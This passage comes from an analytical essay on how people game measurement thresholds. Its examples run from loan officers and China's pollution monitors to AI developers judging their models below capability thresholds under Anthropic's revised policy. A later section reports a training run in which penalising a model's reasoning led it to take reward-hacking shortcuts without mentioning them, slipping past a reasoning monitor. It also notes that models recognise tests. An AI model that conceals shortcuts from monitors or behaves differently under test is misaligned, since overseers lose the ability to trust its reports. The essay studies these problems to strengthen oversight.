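| 70 | Everyone | 400 | 0 | £50,000 |
| 60 | Half of applicants | 400 | 50 | £25,000 |
| 70 | Half of applicants | 350 | 0 | £25,000 |

If everyone games the score, raising the cutoff to 70 restores the right decisions. But the 100 good applicants with scores between 60 and 70 have to pay an average of £500 each to get a loan they already deserved. If half of them are honest and refuse to game the score, the lender rejects those 50.

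The burden is also unequal if gaming is cheaper for some people than for others. An applicant with a true score of 50 who pays £50 a point can reach 70, while one with a true score of 64 who pays £200 a point cannot. The riskier applicant then passes the stricter cutoff and the safer one fails.

The 10-point margin depends on the reward and the cost of gaming. If the loan were worth £2,000, the lender would need a margin of 20 points. More precise measurement would not reduce this margin as it would a guard band, so the lender would do better to use information that is expensive to fake. For instance, if applicants could raise their scores only by paying off debts, much of what they spent would reduce their risk of default.

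### How well the defences work

Automation removes some opportunities for cheating. China's automatic monitors made readings more accurate, and *Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2024) found that pollution monitors also led to more enforcement against local firms and lower pollution overall. But people can still tamper with what reaches the sensor. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near monitoring stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

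Measuring every day prevents people from choosing when to behave well. Zou found no gap at daily monitors, which is reassuring because the EPA often requires more frequent monitoring in dirtier areas, where the temptation should be stronger. But daily monitoring costs about twice as much, $41,000 a year per site instead of $21,000 in EPA figures from 1993. Measuring one day in six at random would be harder to prepare for than the fixed schedule and would require no more samples. However, the EPA chose the fixed schedule partly because a random one would be more expensive to administer. Zou's study did not test a random schedule.

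Another defence is to take the measurement away from people who benefit from the result. In 2016 China transferred operation of its pollution monitoring stations from city governments to six private firms, which the central government selected and paid. City governments then began giving these firms other work. The probability that a city had awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%. After a city awarded such a contract, its reported pollution fell but satellite measurements did not change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that these contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's improvement in those cities.

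The effect on contracts came from city leaders young enough to be promoted, who had the most to gain from good figures. The firms depended on the cities for the rest of their business, though not for their monitoring income. A ban on other contracts would remove this source of influence, but Fisman and colleagues suggest that it might also have discouraged firms from bidding to run the monitors.

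Lenders can change how they pay the people who assess loans. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) studied an experiment in which a bank replaced fixed salaries with pay based on lending volume. Officers made 31% more loans, and default rates rose by 28%. Lenders can also require a second opinion from someone who earns nothing from the loan. In a study of 75,000 mortgage applications, involving risk managers in the decision cut default rates by more than half.

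Moving staff between customers also gives them a reason to report problems before a successor finds them. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that loan officers reported more accurately, and passed on more bad news, when they expected a colleague to take over their borrowers. A problem that a successor uncovers harms an officer's career more than one the officer has already reported.

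Graded consequences reduce the reward for crossing any single line. The European bank paid its officers slightly more for each better rating, but this had little effect. Ratings improved by an average of 0.02 notches between the first and last attempts when the applicant had already passed, compared with 0.61 when the applicant had failed. The comparison is imperfect because officers who already had an acceptable loan may have had less reason to look for mistakes. A lender could also replace a single cutoff with interest rates or loan sizes that change gradually with the estimated risk.

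Gradual payment doesn't remove the incentive to game a threshold if each case is still scored as pass or fail. British doctors' pay rose steadily with the share of patients who met a blood-pressure target, up to a limit. But each patient either met the target or missed it, so a doctor could gain from a tiny change in one reading.

Audits work only if they can detect the kind of cheating people do. The European bank checked the documents for a random sample of loans, but a salary certificate doesn't reveal a debt the officer left out. Suppose cheating earns an officer €100, the bank audits 5% of loans, and an audit finds 40% of false entries. The chance of getting caught is 2%, so the penalty has to exceed €5,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If audits found every false entry, the penalty would only have to exceed €2,000.

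An independent check that the assessed party can't prepare for is more convincing, as the road tests of Volkswagen's cars and the satellite measurements showed. A regulator can keep the timing or content of a test secret and still publish the limit, so honest companies know what they have to achieve. Keeping the limit itself secret is less fair to them and may not work, because anyone who can submit the same case repeatedly can find it.

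The bank could have made repeated attempts much less useful by keeping a record of every attempt and requiring someone other than the loan officer to approve any correction that moved an applicant across the cutoff. Instead, its official systems kept only the last rating, even though Berg and colleagues found that the first rating predicted defaults and the later change added no useful information.

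## Incentives to stay below an AI capability threshold

The loan officers at the European bank earned a fee when they got an applicant past a cutoff. An AI developer has a similar incentive to judge that its model falls below a capability threshold, because it then avoids extra safeguards, a delay or both. Its customers also get the model sooner. If the judgement is wrong, most of the harm falls on other people.

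The treatment-threshold formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model unprotected does 99 times as much damage as adding safeguards to a harmless one. Safeguards are then worthwhile if the model has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. But if the developer pays for all the safeguards and suffers only a tenth of the harm, its own loss ratio is 9.9, and safeguards pay off for it only above about 9%. Both figures rise if crossing the threshold means a pause that costs ten times as much as the safeguards:

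| Consequence of crossing the threshold | Worthwhile for society above | Worthwhile for the developer above |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards | 1% | 9% |
| A pause | 9% | 50% |

If judging a model dangerous could lead to a pause, a developer that considered only its own interests would treat the model as safe even if it had a 40% chance of being dangerous.

Developers also have some reasons to be careful. Amodei argues that being careful helps them recruit. When people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This pressure probably works better for practices that outsiders can see than for a private judgement about a borderline model.

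### The argument behind Anthropic's revision

Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. This incentive could have led to a misleading picture of the risk.

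Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, has written that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, so his account is evidence of the pressure but not of a false assessment.

In the clearest decision on record, Anthropic acted against the incentive to stay below a threshold by activating its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model had crossed it. But those safeguards were practical to implement. The higher levels might have required Anthropic to protect its models against the most capable state-backed hackers, and Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes such security as "currently not possible". Anthropic changed its policy before it had to choose between declaring that a model had crossed a higher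 threshold and continuing to develop models.

The temptation to judge a model to be below a threshold is harder to resist when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. The same tests are too weak to show that the risk is high, and by the time a long laboratory study ends, stronger models are available. An honest assessor could reach either conclusion, so a preference for one can decide the outcome.

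Karnofsky proposes that a bad conclusion in a risk report should not automatically force the company to stop, because he expects the report to be more candid without that consequence. He also argues that binding commitments are hard to get right in a field that changes so quickly, and that a pause by Anthropic alone would mainly help less careful rivals.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics reply that people had relied on the old policy. Mowshowitz (2026) collects some of the evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger responds that he had said only what the conditions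 were, not that Anthropic would never change them.

Under an exception in the old policy, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would be adding little to the risk. It would also have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. The new policy goes further because Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold without the safeguards it recommends for the industry. The critics are therefore right that the change loosened the commitment.

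The two sides agree on more than the talk of betrayal suggests. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable for making the promise. Mowshowitz also would rather see a policy changed openly than quietly broken. The two sides disagree about how much anyone should trust the next set of commitments.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI but give their own views, first reacted negatively to the change. Their main concern was that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, or kept it and used the exception. Using the exception would have given the company a reason to argue that its added risk was small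 even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund prefer an openly explained change to either alternative.

They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use and explain why the company decided to proceed. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest commitments that would have required little of the company, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval before the release of very capable models. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

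The incentive argument is sound, but it doesn't by itself justify dropping the consequence. If the consequence tempts a company to bias its measurements, someone else could do the measuring, as China attempted with its pollution monitors. In a second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz endorses the related objection that a company's experiment in governing itself has failed if it can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would trigger a pause.

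Removing the pause also leaves much of the temptation in place. Anthropic must still decide whether its case for releasing a model is strong enough, and Mowshowitz expects a company to be able to convince itself that it is whenever the release matters enough. The pressure now falls on judging whether the benefits justify the risk, instead of whether a model has crossed a threshold. If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic's risk reports should state unwelcome conclusions more readily than its old assessments did, and outsiders can check this over time.

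### Changing the threshold or its consequences

An AI developer can make a threshold ineffective even if every result it publishes is accurate, most simply by redefining the threshold. In standard risk management, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk, but AI developers can change theirs after seeing how their models perform.

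Anthropic's thresholds for automated research are an example. According to Williams and Freund, the lower of the two thresholds covered any model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. Later that month it dropped the threshold and kept only the higher one, which concerns a doubling of the speed of AI progress. In July it narrowed the higher threshold too, by excluding AI tools that only prevent a slowdown.

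Anthropic published both changes, and nothing shows that it made them to clear a particular model for deployment. But a model that could do an entry-level researcher's job no longer crosses any of the company's thresholds for automated research.

The February revision also removed radiological and nuclear weapons and references to cyber operations from the policy. Cyber operations had been under assessment but had no formal threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may now think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz wonders whether cyber operations were removed because the models would pass every test. Both explanations are guesses, but the policy had no cyber threshold for Claude Mythos Preview to cross when Anthropic announced the model in April.

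A company can also keep a threshold but weaken the safeguards required once it is crossed. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first activated that level. It gave a reason, but the timing illustrates the problem. In 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

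### Choosing tests and limiting elicitation

A developer with several tests can influence the result by choosing which ones to run and how to combine them. GPT-6 Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. If OpenAI had required all four, Astra would have stayed below the High level. If OpenAI had counted refusals as wrong answers, Astra would have exceeded the threshold on only two. OpenAI chose the more cautious option each time, but its written policy contains no formula requiring it to.

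There appears to be no well-documented case of a developer choosing its tests to keep a model below a threshold. This is limited reassurance, because outsiders rarely learn which tests a developer tried and dropped.

A developer can also influence a score by choosing how much effort to put into elicitation. More effort can raise the best score that testers have seen but cannot lower it, so a developer that prefers a low score has an incentive to stop early. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, but nobody has shown that it or any other developer held back effort deliberately. A tight schedule would have the same effect on the score.

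### A baseline that rises with each release

Marginal risk depends on what a developer compares its model with. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of success without AI, and a company may release a model if it adds less than 3 percentage points. Several companies then release models in turn, each slightly more helpful to attackers than the last. The figures are invented:

| Release | Attackers' chance of success | Added since the previous release | Added since before AI |
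|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 9% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 11% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 13% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 15% | 2 points | 10 points |

If each company uses the previous release as its baseline, all five models meet the limit, yet together they triple the attackers' chance of success. With a fixed baseline, only the first model would meet the limit.

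The moving baseline is reasonable for a single decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available to everyone. But each release becomes an excuse for the next, and the risks can add up, much as several polluters can each meet a limit on individual risk while their neighbours face a large total risk.

OpenAI and Google define their biological capability thresholds against fixed baselines. But both allow comparisons with rivals when deciding which safeguards to use or whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so the baseline can still rise at that stage.

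Williams and Freund trace how such an allowance widened through successive versions of Anthropic's policy. In the 2023 version, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if a rival was on track to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Since 2026, Anthropic has started from a lower level of protection and promised to add more mainly if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

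Reflection used this reasoning in a release decision when it assessed Beam by comparison with a rival's model. No full series like the one in the table has come to light, and one would be hard to document because companies do not use a common measure of risk. Publishing the total risk beside the marginal risk would at least make the drift visible, and Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to include both.

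### Training that changes the measurement

A measurement can also become less informative by accident. In October 2026, Google described a small training run, unrelated to its production models, in which a penalty for earning rewards without doing the task as intended accidentally applied to the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked.

The results appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

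| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who tracked only the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk. A monitor that caught every openly discussed shortcut would have missed about one in nine of all shortcuts at the start of training and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. These effect sizes may not hold in larger runs.

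Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Likewise, if training rewards a low reading on any test or monitor that informs a release decision, the reading can fall while the danger stays the same or grows, even if nobody meant to hide anything. Developers should therefore keep at least some of their measurements out of training. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so they may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

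### Evaluators inside the companies

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it promised outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances, arguing that no well-established organisations existed to do more. Williams and Freund replied that committing to work with such organisations would help create them.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company, go some way towards meeting this criticism. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describe the first arrangements:

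| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six staff from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | No veto for Anthropic, but it can require narrow redactions | Independent, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

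Anthropic also works with other evaluators, who have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Access matters most for the choice of tests and for elicitation, which outsiders otherwise see least. An evaluator who works alongside the staff may find out which tests the company dropped and how hard it tried to bring out a model's abilities. METR's broad access at Anthropic seems better suited to this than an agreed scope, since a company that sets the scope can leave out the most awkward question. Embedded evaluators can do less about redefinition, which companies mostly do in public, or about a rising baseline, which depends on other companies' releases.

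Evaluators have influence mainly through their right to publish, so delays and redactions could weaken that influence considerably. OpenAI released Astra two days after concluding that it had reached the Critical level. A report published a month later could have led to new restrictions on Astra or affected the next release, but it could not have changed the original decision. If a company removes a passage, evaluators should at least be free to say whether the missing information would change their conclusion. Anthropic's policy already calls for such a judgement when outsiders review a heavily redacted risk report.

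Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners represent a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices. METR can only persuade or publish, and its evaluators depend on the companies for access. A formal right to report does not guarantee independence either. China's pollution-monitoring firms worked under government contracts and still became less reliable when cities gave them other business.

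Before these announcements, a voluntary accord had called for outside checks at more companies. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and the president of OpenAI, signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Under the accord, each company should have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls work, and a board committee should make sure that the company fixes any problems. An auditor could confirm that every control works as intended without asking whether the company set its thresholds in the right place.

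The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei wants legislation that includes embedded evaluators. Even if a law gave evaluators no power to block releases, it could guarantee their access, so that a company could not end it after an unwelcome report.
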